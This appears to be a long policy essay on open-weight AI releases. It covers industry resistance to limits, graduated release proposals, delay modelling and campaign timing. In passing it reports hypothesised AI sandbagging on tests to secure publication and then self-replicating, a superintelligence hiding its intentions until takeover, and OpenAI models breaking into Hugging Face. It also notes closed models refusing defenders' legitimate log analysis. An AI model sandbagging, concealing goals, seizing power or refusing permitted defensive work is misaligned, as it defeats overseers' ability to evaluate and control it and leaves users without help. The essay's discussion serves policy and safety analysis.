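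More importantly, Greenblatt is criticising campaigns, meaning things like lobbying, organising employees and writing opinion pieces. He doesn't count merely saying that something is bad, and he is sympathetic to people who say that releasing a model with a substantial chance of such abilities is unacceptably dangerous. One reader went further and wanted some people to call open release a terrible idea in advance, so that they would have credibility if things went wrong. Declining to call a release safe is even easier, but it probably achieves less too, because most of the mechanisms Volokh describes work through the release itself.

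Greenblatt would prefer to hold companies to their own rules. He thinks people should object if a company releases a model that exceeds the limit in its safety policy, or quietly weakens the policy. He would not want them to demand a lower limit just to set a precedent. Objecting to broken or weakened policies could also make later releases harder to push through, without requiring anyone to claim that a weak model is dangerous.

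## Do open releases create groups that will resist later limits?

Even if nobody treats a release as a precedent, it can make later limits harder to pass, because the model's users then have something to lose. Hard-liners fear that when a company publishes a capable model for free, startups, large firms and researchers will adopt it because it is cheap and they can modify it. Once these users have trained it on their own data, built products around it and set their prices by what it costs to run, switching to a closed model would mean higher bills and months of rework. Hard-liners expect them to organise against any limit a government then proposes. The people the limit would protect have no such reason to organise, because they don't know which of them would be harmed without it.

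Companies that build on an open model can lose a lot of money if they have to give it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a startup spends $50,000 a month running an open model, that a closed one would cost $150,000 a month, and that rebuilding its product would cost $300,000. Losing the open model would cost the startup $1.5 million in the first year. Two hundred such companies would together lose $300 million, and they could easily afford lobbyists.

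### Policy feedback and Collingridge's dilemma

Political scientists call this process policy feedback, in which a policy or practice creates groups that later defend it. Paul Pierson explained how it works in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy can give people money and a reason to organise, encourage them to make commitments that are hard to reverse, and change what they regard as normal. The Grand Army of the Republic, the main organisation of American Civil War veterans, is a well-known example. It grew quickly after Congress made pensions more generous in 1879, and then campaigned for better ones.

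Pierson was writing about government policies, and a Chinese company's decision to publish a model is not one. The closest equivalent is a government's choice to leave open weights unregulated. Unlike pensioners, who lose their income if the government stops paying, a firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a ban on new releases. The theory therefore predicts much stronger resistance to a ban on using existing models than to a limit on future ones. A limit on future models would still deny firms later versions, which matters if their competitors are using newer closed models.

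The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol partly fits this pattern. Carmakers and refiners designed around it for decades, and the United States took from the 1970s until 1996 to phase it out for road vehicles. But doctors had warned about it in the 1920s, so ignorance of the harms only partly explains the delay.

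Hard-liners can cite Collingridge as a reason to act early, but he argued that acting early is also risky, because people who restrict a technology before they know its harms may restrict a harmless one. He advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. Publishing weights does poorly by that standard, since nobody can recall the copies.

### What prompted the July 2026 letter

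The best-documented case of organised resistance began with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The week after Moonshot announced the model, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) reported that Bessent also raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and of making American firms disclose their use of Chinese models.

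American companies had reason to take the threats seriously. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in June the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns.

Startups responded first. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and other officials on behalf of nearly 200 companies. They warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead. They also wanted strong American open models and continued access to the open models already available worldwide, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese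 Open Weight AI*.

Two days later Nvidia and Microsoft led a larger campaign with the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The next day Microsoft put the total at more than 270.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They say open weights also increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Shepard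 (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

The signatories' wish for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" should worry hard-liners most. The signatories name no level of capability at which a developer should withhold a model. If lawmakers took this literally, they could act only after the harm had occurred, which is the position Collingridge warned about.

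### Who signed, and what they stood to lose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the letter's first list of signatories. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open weights, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. OpenAI and Google signed the weekend after the letter came out, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, attributes this to the attention their absence had attracted. Anthropic did not sign and published its own response.

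Neither late signatory depends on open models for most of its business. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer, because it had just had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, because the letter opposes "premature restrictions" without naming a bill. A company can support the letter and still want federal testing of new models.

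The signatories' interests differ a good deal, and some have more than one.

| Main interest | Examples | What limits on open models could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips and computers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Customers who run their own models |
| Hosting open models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Hugging Face | Much of what they sell |
| Making open models | Meta, Mistral, Nous Research | The right to publish their own work |
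| Building products on models | Replit, Perplexity, Notion | Cheap models and a choice of supplier |
| Investing in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Some of the value of their investments |
| Selling mainly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Little directly, and they might gain |

By a rough count, only six of the 25 organisations on the first list of signatories, in Nvidia's copy of the letter, mainly sold software that could run on other companies' models. Most of the others were suppliers, model developers or investors. Huxiu also found some double counting, because Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed separately from the American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose creation they led in 2025. Nathan Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed later, so he is not a neutral observer when he takes a fairly relaxed view of today's open models.

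Nvidia has the clearest interest in open models. It needs customers who run their own models, because the leading closed developers are trying to make their own chips. According to the Journal of Democracy, Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models.

The July letter is therefore an imperfect example of policy feedback. The theory is about groups that come to rely on a practice, but many of the leading signatories were companies that sell to those groups. Some, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Y Combinator, had also opposed limits long before K3, when they fought California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. The startups' letter fits the theory better, because companies that said they relied on open models formed a new association when they thought they might lose them.

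### How much depends on open models?

The available figures show that open models are widely used, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to stop that use. Particle News' *China Overtakes U.S. in Open-Source AI Downloads* cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which found that Chinese models accounted for 17% of new downloads of open models over one year and American ones for 15.8%. But a student who tries a model once and a hospital that relies on it may each count as one download.

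*中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (Zhang Ying, 2026), an article for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, cites the Little Tech Association's letter, which reports that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built their products directly on Chinese open models. The association campaigns against a ban, so it is likely to attract companies that a ban would hurt, and the share among all startups is probably lower. Zhang also reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens used in the United States peaked at 46%. A token share can exaggerate dependence, because companies send their bulk work to the cheapest model and may keep closed models for the tasks they care about most.

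The most repeated figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Particle News reports that up to 80% of the AI startups pitching to the firm build on Chinese open models. In Zhang's version, the 80% refers only to startups that use open models. If a quarter of all startups used open models, that would be only 20% of the total.

Large companies use these models too. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

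None of these figures measures how hard it is to switch models. A developer who rents a model through a marketplace can often replace it by changing a line or two of code, but a company that has trained the model on its own records and tested it for a regulator may need months. Price probably keeps more users on open models than technical difficulty does. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host published weights, so competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Users could switch from one Chinese model to another quite easily, but a ban on all of them would remove most of the cheap alternatives at once.

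Academic researchers report a stronger dependence. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Safety research also relies on open models, because outsiders need a model's weights to examine and retrain it. But these accounts come from people who use the models, and they don't show how much research would stop without them.

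### Did the resistance change policy?

By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a milder response that combines limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

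In November Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Its sources said the aim was to discourage use without new "restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing". This was the mildest of the three measures Bessent had raised in July, and it wasn't clear that even this had much support inside the administration.

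This is good evidence for the hard-liners' forecast, since officials were apparently choosing a weaker measure partly because they expected companies to object to a stronger one. It does not show how much the letters mattered, because the officials also wanted to avoid a dispute with China, the administration disliked regulation in general, and its adviser David Sacks already publicly supported open weights.

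The dispute was mainly about which country the models came from and whether their developers had copied American work. A company that opposes a ban on all Chinese models might accept a rule against publishing a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The July campaign therefore shows that users and suppliers will resist losing models they already have, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a future limit on more dangerous models.

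### A proposal to guarantee open releases

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a bargain that would give open-model users a regular benefit, somewhat like a pension. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation, without facing charges of collusion. Under the proposal, any developer that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

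The institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and turn to Chinese models. A schedule would solve that problem, but it would also deepen the dependence that hard-liners fear. Companies would invest expecting next year's model and would have reason to object if an evaluator failed it.

The required evaluations still go beyond current American law. If the evaluators are independent and can block a release, the bargain could protect the public better than voluntary releases do, at least from American models. But evaluators would face the most pressure when a model was both useful and possibly dangerous. The tests would then be least able to settle whether it was safe, and many customers would be waiting for it.

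### Would refusing to call today's releases safe help?

If the hard-liners are right that each release makes later limits less likely, the effect still comes mainly from the releases, as with precedents, and the hard-liners don't control those. Moonshot published K3 for its own reasons, and companies adopted it because it was good and cheap. The hypothetical startup would lose $1.5 million without its open model whether or not a campaign group had called the model safe.

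The July signatories didn't need an admission from their opponents either. In their letter, they appeal to the history of open-source software, to competition and to the needs of defenders. They don't cite any critic who had accepted earlier releases, although they could have quoted MIRI's cautious 2024 statement or Mowshowitz's recent admissions.

A concession could still have a small effect. A hospital or university that is nervous about open models might adopt one sooner if somebody who worries about AI said it was safe. But most of the startups in the July campaign had chosen their models without that reassurance.

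Conceding that today's releases are safe for now might even reduce later resistance if the speaker also names a limit. A company that expects governments to stop open releases above that limit can keep a closed model as a backup, or avoid promising customers features that need a stronger open one. A campaigner who refuses to call any release safe gives companies no limit to plan around. But few companies would change their plans because of a campaigner's warning, so this advantage is probably small too, unless lawmakers start to take up the limit.

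Policy feedback therefore gives hard-liners a reason to seek limits soon, before more companies come to rely on stronger open models, but very little reason to withhold an opinion about the models already published.

### When the users are right to resist

The theory explains why groups defend a practice, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. Pensioners who organise to protect a good pension are doing what Pierson would predict, and they are right to do it. Users of open models have several legitimate interests, and limits on releasing the weights of the strongest models would affect some of those interests much more than others.

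Most businesses want low prices and a choice of suppliers, and models below the frontier can often meet those needs. The signatories imply this when they recommend keeping frontier-scale models for genuine frontier problems and using smaller, specialised ones elsewhere. A limit on only the most capable open models would therefore affect such businesses fairly little. It would matter more to those who want open models to compete on price with the best closed ones. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices, and that K3 was exceptionally good at design in early tests.

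Privacy is harder to protect under a limit. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI for the Human Rights Foundation, writes in the Journal of Democracy that governments can demand users' records from the companies that run closed models. Many people under authoritarian governments also lack the bank card needed to pay for one. A model on an activist's own machine avoids both problems. Gladstein says models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need, so his case depends on better open models becoming available. Those models do not need to be at the frontier, however, and more efficient small models could help activists even under a limit.

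Open models can give users more freedom from censorship, because users can remove restrictions that a company or government has built in. But many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which, as the Manhattan Institute points out, must follow Beijing's rules on content. Users may not notice every bias they would want to remove.

Researchers might be able to do some of their work with substitutes. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large developers to publish small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in similar ways. Outsiders could use these to study safety without getting the weights of the strongest models. A small model may lack the abilities that safety researchers most need to understand, so this would help with only some questions.

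The conflict is sharpest over cyber defence. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but the models refused for security reasons. It used open models on its own machines instead, Axios reports. Its engineers had a legitimate and urgent need for a capable model that nobody could switch off. Closed developers could reduce this need by giving trusted defenders access in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a small company under attack may not have that access.

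Limits would also create groups that defend them. If governments stopped companies from publishing strong models, closed developers would face less competition and could spend money on keeping the rule, even if later evidence showed that it was too strict. Critics such as Sacks already call this regulatory capture, according to Axios. Users who resist a limit because they doubt that anyone would ever lift it are making the same argument about entrenchment that hard-liners make about open releases.

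## What do graduated positions propose, and do they meet the objections?

Supporters of graduated positions would let developers keep publishing most of the models that businesses, activists and researchers now use. They disagree about the level of capability at which to object, who decides when a model has reached it, and what happens then.

### Four designs

The most detailed scheme comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, which wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and reissued it as a research paper in February 2026. CFG wants government bodies such as AISI to set risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved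 scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would stay unpublished.

CFG doesn't ask developers to withdraw existing models, and it thinks many of them may count as low-risk under a credible standard. But like hard-liners, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

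Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic is less specific. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He backed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones, but he doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or say who would run the tests or which result would stop a release. Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

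Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that an American standards body do the testing, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and formal rules could follow once the tests had proved reliable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an industry consensus forming around outside testing.

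In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt expects open release to do more harm than good once models can speed up algorithmic progress about 1.5 times, so that a year's improvements take eight months. He sets another limit at autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that a model can copy itself and survive without human help. He is less certain about a limit for models that greatly speed up research on new bioweapons. He doesn't propose anyone to enforce these limits, but he says a company would be acting unilaterally and aggressively if it published a model with a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make bioweapons, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

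The fourth design is the waiting period that would let defenders use a new model before its weights are released. In July 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) proposed in *Twitter thread on open-source AI* that the wait be compulsory if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. He credits the idea to Sam Marks, whose *Thoughts on open source AI* borrows it from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually give others a reasonable time to fix it before publishing the details. For example, after researchers broke SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic method, users had 90 days to stop using it. Ngo wants a fixed wait because he fears that bureaucracy and special interests would prolong a flexible one.

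| Design | What triggers a limit | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Thresholds that safety institutes have yet to set | Safety institutes set the thresholds and developers apply them | Downloads for vetted researchers, sandbox access or no release |
| Amodei | A "sufficiently capable" model | Not stated | Mandatory tests, with no stated result that stops a release |
| Greenblatt | Algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or autonomous replication | Not stated | Release does net harm, though campaigning against it may not be worthwhile |
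| Ngo | Open models about to catch up with closed ones | Not stated | A fixed wait before publication |

### Do the designs allow for mistakes?

The risk that tests miss dangerous abilities matters least for Ngo's delay, because every new model waits equally long whatever the testers find. People may also discover what the tests missed during the wait. But the weights come out when the time is up, even if defenders aren't ready. Marks only about half endorsed his own proposal, mainly because he doubted that evaluators would catch every danger. He also worried that a harmless open model might become dangerous if combined with a stronger model released later.

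Greenblatt's replication limit may be the hardest to test for. One of his readers feared that a powerful model would deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, get published, and then spread on its own. Greenblatt wants independent experts to examine companies' tests and comment freely in public. Ngo doubts that replication deserves so much attention. He thinks rogue models spreading across the internet wouldn't gain much power, and worries more about AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions. Supporters of a graduated approach can therefore differ on which abilities should count.

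CFG's vetted downloads have a separate weakness, since a single leak could make the weights public for good. If 500 researchers hold copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Sandboxes largely avoid this problem because researchers never receive the weights, but they limit what researchers can do.

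None of the four designs includes a figure for the margin needed to cover later improvements. Greenblatt's limits mark the point where he expects harm to overtake benefit, so adding a margin would mean giving up some releases that he thinks do more good than harm. He sees help for outside safety research as the main benefit of these releases, but one reader doubted it. The reader had found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models, and they mostly seemed to use models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. A reply pointed out that people also use a Llama model with 70 billion and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones. If the reader is still right, a stricter limit on the very largest models would hinder safety research only a little.

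*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ties access more closely to capability. Educational models are exempt from the restrictions on frontier systems, researchers and developers get models that match their needs, and only vetted organisations get frontier abilities, through a controlled service. The design relies on keeping the tiers separate, so that a safety failure in the lowest tier doesn't give anyone the abilities of the highest. But if the lower-tier weights are public, people may bring those models closer to frontier abilities by finding better ways to train and use them.

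None of the four designs sets a date when its limit expires or must be renewed. The Centre for Future Generations expects its framework to grow from voluntary efforts into binding law and to need continual adaptation, which is sensible but easy to postpone. A fixed limit can become too loose as people find better methods, or too strict as defences improve. Greenblatt, for example, thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs with known pathogens, though not from models that help experts develop new ones. Once a model's weights are published, however, a review can change the rule only for later models.

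### How much does a delay help?

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, while defenders with little money often can't. A restriction may therefore delay those defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

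In Commey's mathematical model, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. If each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, about 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders will have one after a year. Publishing the AI model at that point would give something new to the other 39% of the attackers and the other 50% of the defenders. It would also help nearly all the casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Whether publication does more good than harm therefore depends on what each group would do with the AI model. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some conditions.

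A defender-first wait succeeds, in this model, only if defenders put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the wait lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)].

The table uses Commey's assumed rate for attackers, 0.95 a year, and two invented rates for defenders.

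| Wait before publication | Chance of success if defenders need one month on average | Chance if they need six months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 30% | 6% |
| 30 days | 61% | 15% |
| 90 days | 89% | 35% |
| One year | 93% | 64% |

A longer wait helps slow defenders most, but even an endless wait would protect them only 68% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a service. UK AISI and CAISI published their first test results after seven days, so even a short wait can be long enough for an official check. The check was limited because Moonshot's hosting setup allowed only some of their tests, and testers who reach a model through its service usually can't retrain it as an attacker with the weights could. UK AISI and CAISI also had no power to stop the release over bad results.

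Waiting helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because defenders can repair software in days or weeks. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences against it would take years at best. A 90-day wait would do little against that threat.

### What can governments enforce?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This was a blunt restriction, but it took effect because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Khawam argues that export controls can still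 reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. An article in Tech Policy Press gives this loss of control as the reason open weights have so far escaped export licensing.

An effective limit therefore has to apply before publication. The United States has begun to review models before release, but from a hard-liner's point of view it reviews the wrong ones, because developers can still correct a mistake in a closed model after release but not in an open-weight one. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House showed AI companies a framework on 4 August under which they would voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, although they may face review later if their abilities leap forward.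 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

Outsiders can't check where the framework draws its line. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) listed the choice of models among the points still unclear in *The Many Open Questions*.

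A compulsory American limit might also face a constitutional objection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Those protections could conflict with the hard-liners' wish to make developers prove that a release is safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt decision by a court. If courts treated weights like films, the government would have to show quickly that a model was dangerous.

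No American rule directly binds Chinese developers, and Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. China has commercial reasons to keep releasing open weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving weights away, selling the technology around them and profiting from the dependence that follows. But Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that Beijing will keep tolerating the release of ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. China could use its draft export controls to stop such releases if it dropped the automatic licences.

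A US ban on American companies using foreign open models wouldn't stop attackers from using them, since, as Amodei points out, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also take tools away from defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to China's open model GLM-5.2 and said that the analysis took hours instead of days. Uren cites this case in arguing against an outright ban.

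Governments can also try to restrict access to what developers need to build strong models. Amodei's chip controls and measures against distillation are meant to do this. Companies can do some of this themselves. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history, which limits one way of extracting a model's reasoning. Just Security argued in August that export controls can gain time and still hold back some rivals, but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because people worldwide now build on open releases.

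A total ban on open frontier weights would face the same problem with foreign developers. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement one at all. If ten developers could publish a dangerous model and each has a 95% chance of obeying the rule, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whether the rule forbids every frontier release or only the dangerous ones.

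However, developers may not comply equally with the two kinds of rule. A total ban is easier to check, because anyone can see whether weights are online, but it takes testing to find out whether a model exceeds a capability limit. Developers would give up less under a graduated rule, so more of them might accept it.

If one developer broke the rule, a dangerous model would be in public hands permanently, but the other developers' restraint would still have helped. If the developer that broke the rule was six months behind the others, for example, defenders would have had six more months to prepare.

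### A conditional concession

Opponents could concede something about today's models without endorsing open release in general. A campaign group might use wording like this, which is only an illustration:

> As of 5 December 2026, this organisation accepts that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably safe to publish. OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and those copies did not clearly outperform OpenAI's closed model o3. We also accept that Kimi K3, as published, probably cannot carry out a catastrophic cyberattack by itself. In UK and US tests, it never ran code of its choosing in 41 browser tasks, although it once completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended network. We make no such claim about retrained versions of K3, K3's abilities in biology, or GLM-5.3. We will oppose publishing any model that takes full control of one or more of 100 test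 programs after testers have spent at least $1 million on computing to make it more dangerous. We believe serious danger begins at about six in 100, the score of Mythos Preview, and we set our limit lower to allow for weak tests and later improvements. We will also oppose publishing a model if tests cannot rule out that it would seriously help novices with biological weapons. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or sooner if anyone shows that a modified version of gpt-oss-120b has crossed either limit.

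The evidence separates K3 from GLM-5.3 fairly well. A model with GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's browser test (50 in 410) would have only about a 0.5% chance of failing 41 times in a row, though the two sets of testers may have worked differently. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2, but K3 produced no verified solutions on the company's hardest set of tasks. The statement doesn't cover K3's biology capabilities because K3's high score on SecureBio's molecular biology test doesn't settle whether it could seriously help a novice.

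The expiry date is about six months away because AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. By June, open models may well match the closed models of December.

This wording answers much of the precedent objection, because the reason for accepting K3 is also a reason to object to a stronger model. It only partly answers the objection about weak testing. A model that takes control of 4% of such programs would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 programs, but a model with a 1% success rate would have only a 63% chance. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's doubts about o3 may also find the comparison with it unconvincing.

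The margin for later gains could fail too. Under the statement, testers would have caught the danger in GLM-5.2 only if they had retrained it about as well as Z.ai did when it turned the model into GLM-5.3 within two months. The condition on biology errs toward being too strict. Many of the best open models of late 2026 would probably fail it, since Anthropic couldn't rule out such help from Opus 4 in May 2025.

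Supporters of open release could still quote only the first sentence. Z.ai or Moonshot could also publish a stronger model the day after the group objected to it.

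## Is it wise to fight open release before it does visible harm?

Opponents can say what limit they would put on open release without campaigning for it. Among people who fear advanced AI equally, some want to fight open release now, while others would wait until an open model has done visible harm.

### An argument from 2023

By the autumn of 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had been warning people worried about AI not to make enemies of the open-source community. Mowshowitz answered in his newsletter that people would have to stop sufficiently powerful open-source AI if they wanted to live, so he didn't see how to avoid angering that community. A critic, apparently Ngo, replied in the comments.

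The critic thought fighting open release was probably the wrong battle for now. He expected AI to advance so fast in the final stretch before superintelligence that open models would not matter much. He also expected clear cases of misuse before then that would reduce enthusiasm for openness. He thought a campaign before those cases appeared would make AI safety advocates, already associated with big technology companies, look like bullies, and would make open-source supporters more loyal to their group. He preferred to limit the training of large models by anyone, because this would bind Meta and Mistral, which published their weights, as well as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

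Mowshowitz replied that a movement has to prepare before a crisis or it will waste the crisis. He added that "if we need to do X, mostly you should say so". He thought a common rule for open and closed models would be harder to win, because open models need stricter limits and every leading AI company would fight limits that strict. He also didn't expect supporters of open release to change their position. He thought they took each release without a catastrophe as more evidence for their view, and he couldn't think of a prominent supporter who had said what would change their mind, short of something that killed most people.

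The critic thought Mowshowitz was misreading supporters of open release, and that they were holding on to a norm that had worked well for almost every earlier technology. He suggested treating most of them as five times less open to abstract arguments than Mowshowitz and five times more responsive to social consensus. On that view, they would change their position once the danger felt concrete and people around them began to worry.

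Events since then partly support both forecasts. More than 270 organisations had signed Microsoft and Nvidia's letter by August 2026, which fits Mowshowitz's forecast that quiet years would harden supporters. But the signatories were responding to threats of sanctions and a ban, which also fits the critic's forecast that supporters would rally when attacked.

October's vulnerability disclosures led Lambert, who supports open models, to give some of the people raising the alarm more credit, but he largely stood by his view that others had exaggerated the danger. Mowshowitz admits that some opponents called for limits too early, which partly supports the critic's point about timing but doesn't weaken the case for preparing.

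Milder demands can still provoke a fight. When Anthropic asked in July 2026 for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, an open-source developer called this "what amounts to a ban" (Iaso 2026, *Anthropic posted cringe on main*). But Anthropic sells closed models, and a critic with no commercial interest might have faced less suspicion.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

In Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander made a detailed case for waiting. He argues that people resent even small burdens of preparing for a disaster before it happens, but that governments react strongly afterwards, some would say too strongly, as they did to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to COVID-19. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of political capital, and Alexander would do it only where the first disaster would come too late to be a useful warning.

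He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test. An AI that planned to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so nobody should count on seeing a failed attempt first. Researchers may also need years to prepare for such an AI.

He thinks misuse of open models fails the test. Criminals who use them for hacking may do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks worry him more, but most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would also make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first sign might be anthrax letters that kill two people instead of one, and he expects even that to make a government panic and ban everything.

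Open models could also take part in a takeover. Alexander thinks this threat is limited as long as the best closed models stay about six months ahead, because aligned closed models could use those months to warn people and help them prepare. That only works if developers learn to align the closed models, and he says nobody currently knows how.

The American licence requirement of June 2026 and China's draft export controls are exceptions to Alexander's premise about governments, since both came before any open model had caused a disaster. If governments sometimes act on a model's demonstrated abilities alone, early warnings may achieve more than he expects.

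He also counts the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example of his pattern, but the White House framework that followed in August was voluntary and exempted American open-weight models. OpenAI's models carried out that attack, so the exemption is weak evidence of how officials would respond to an attack that used published weights.

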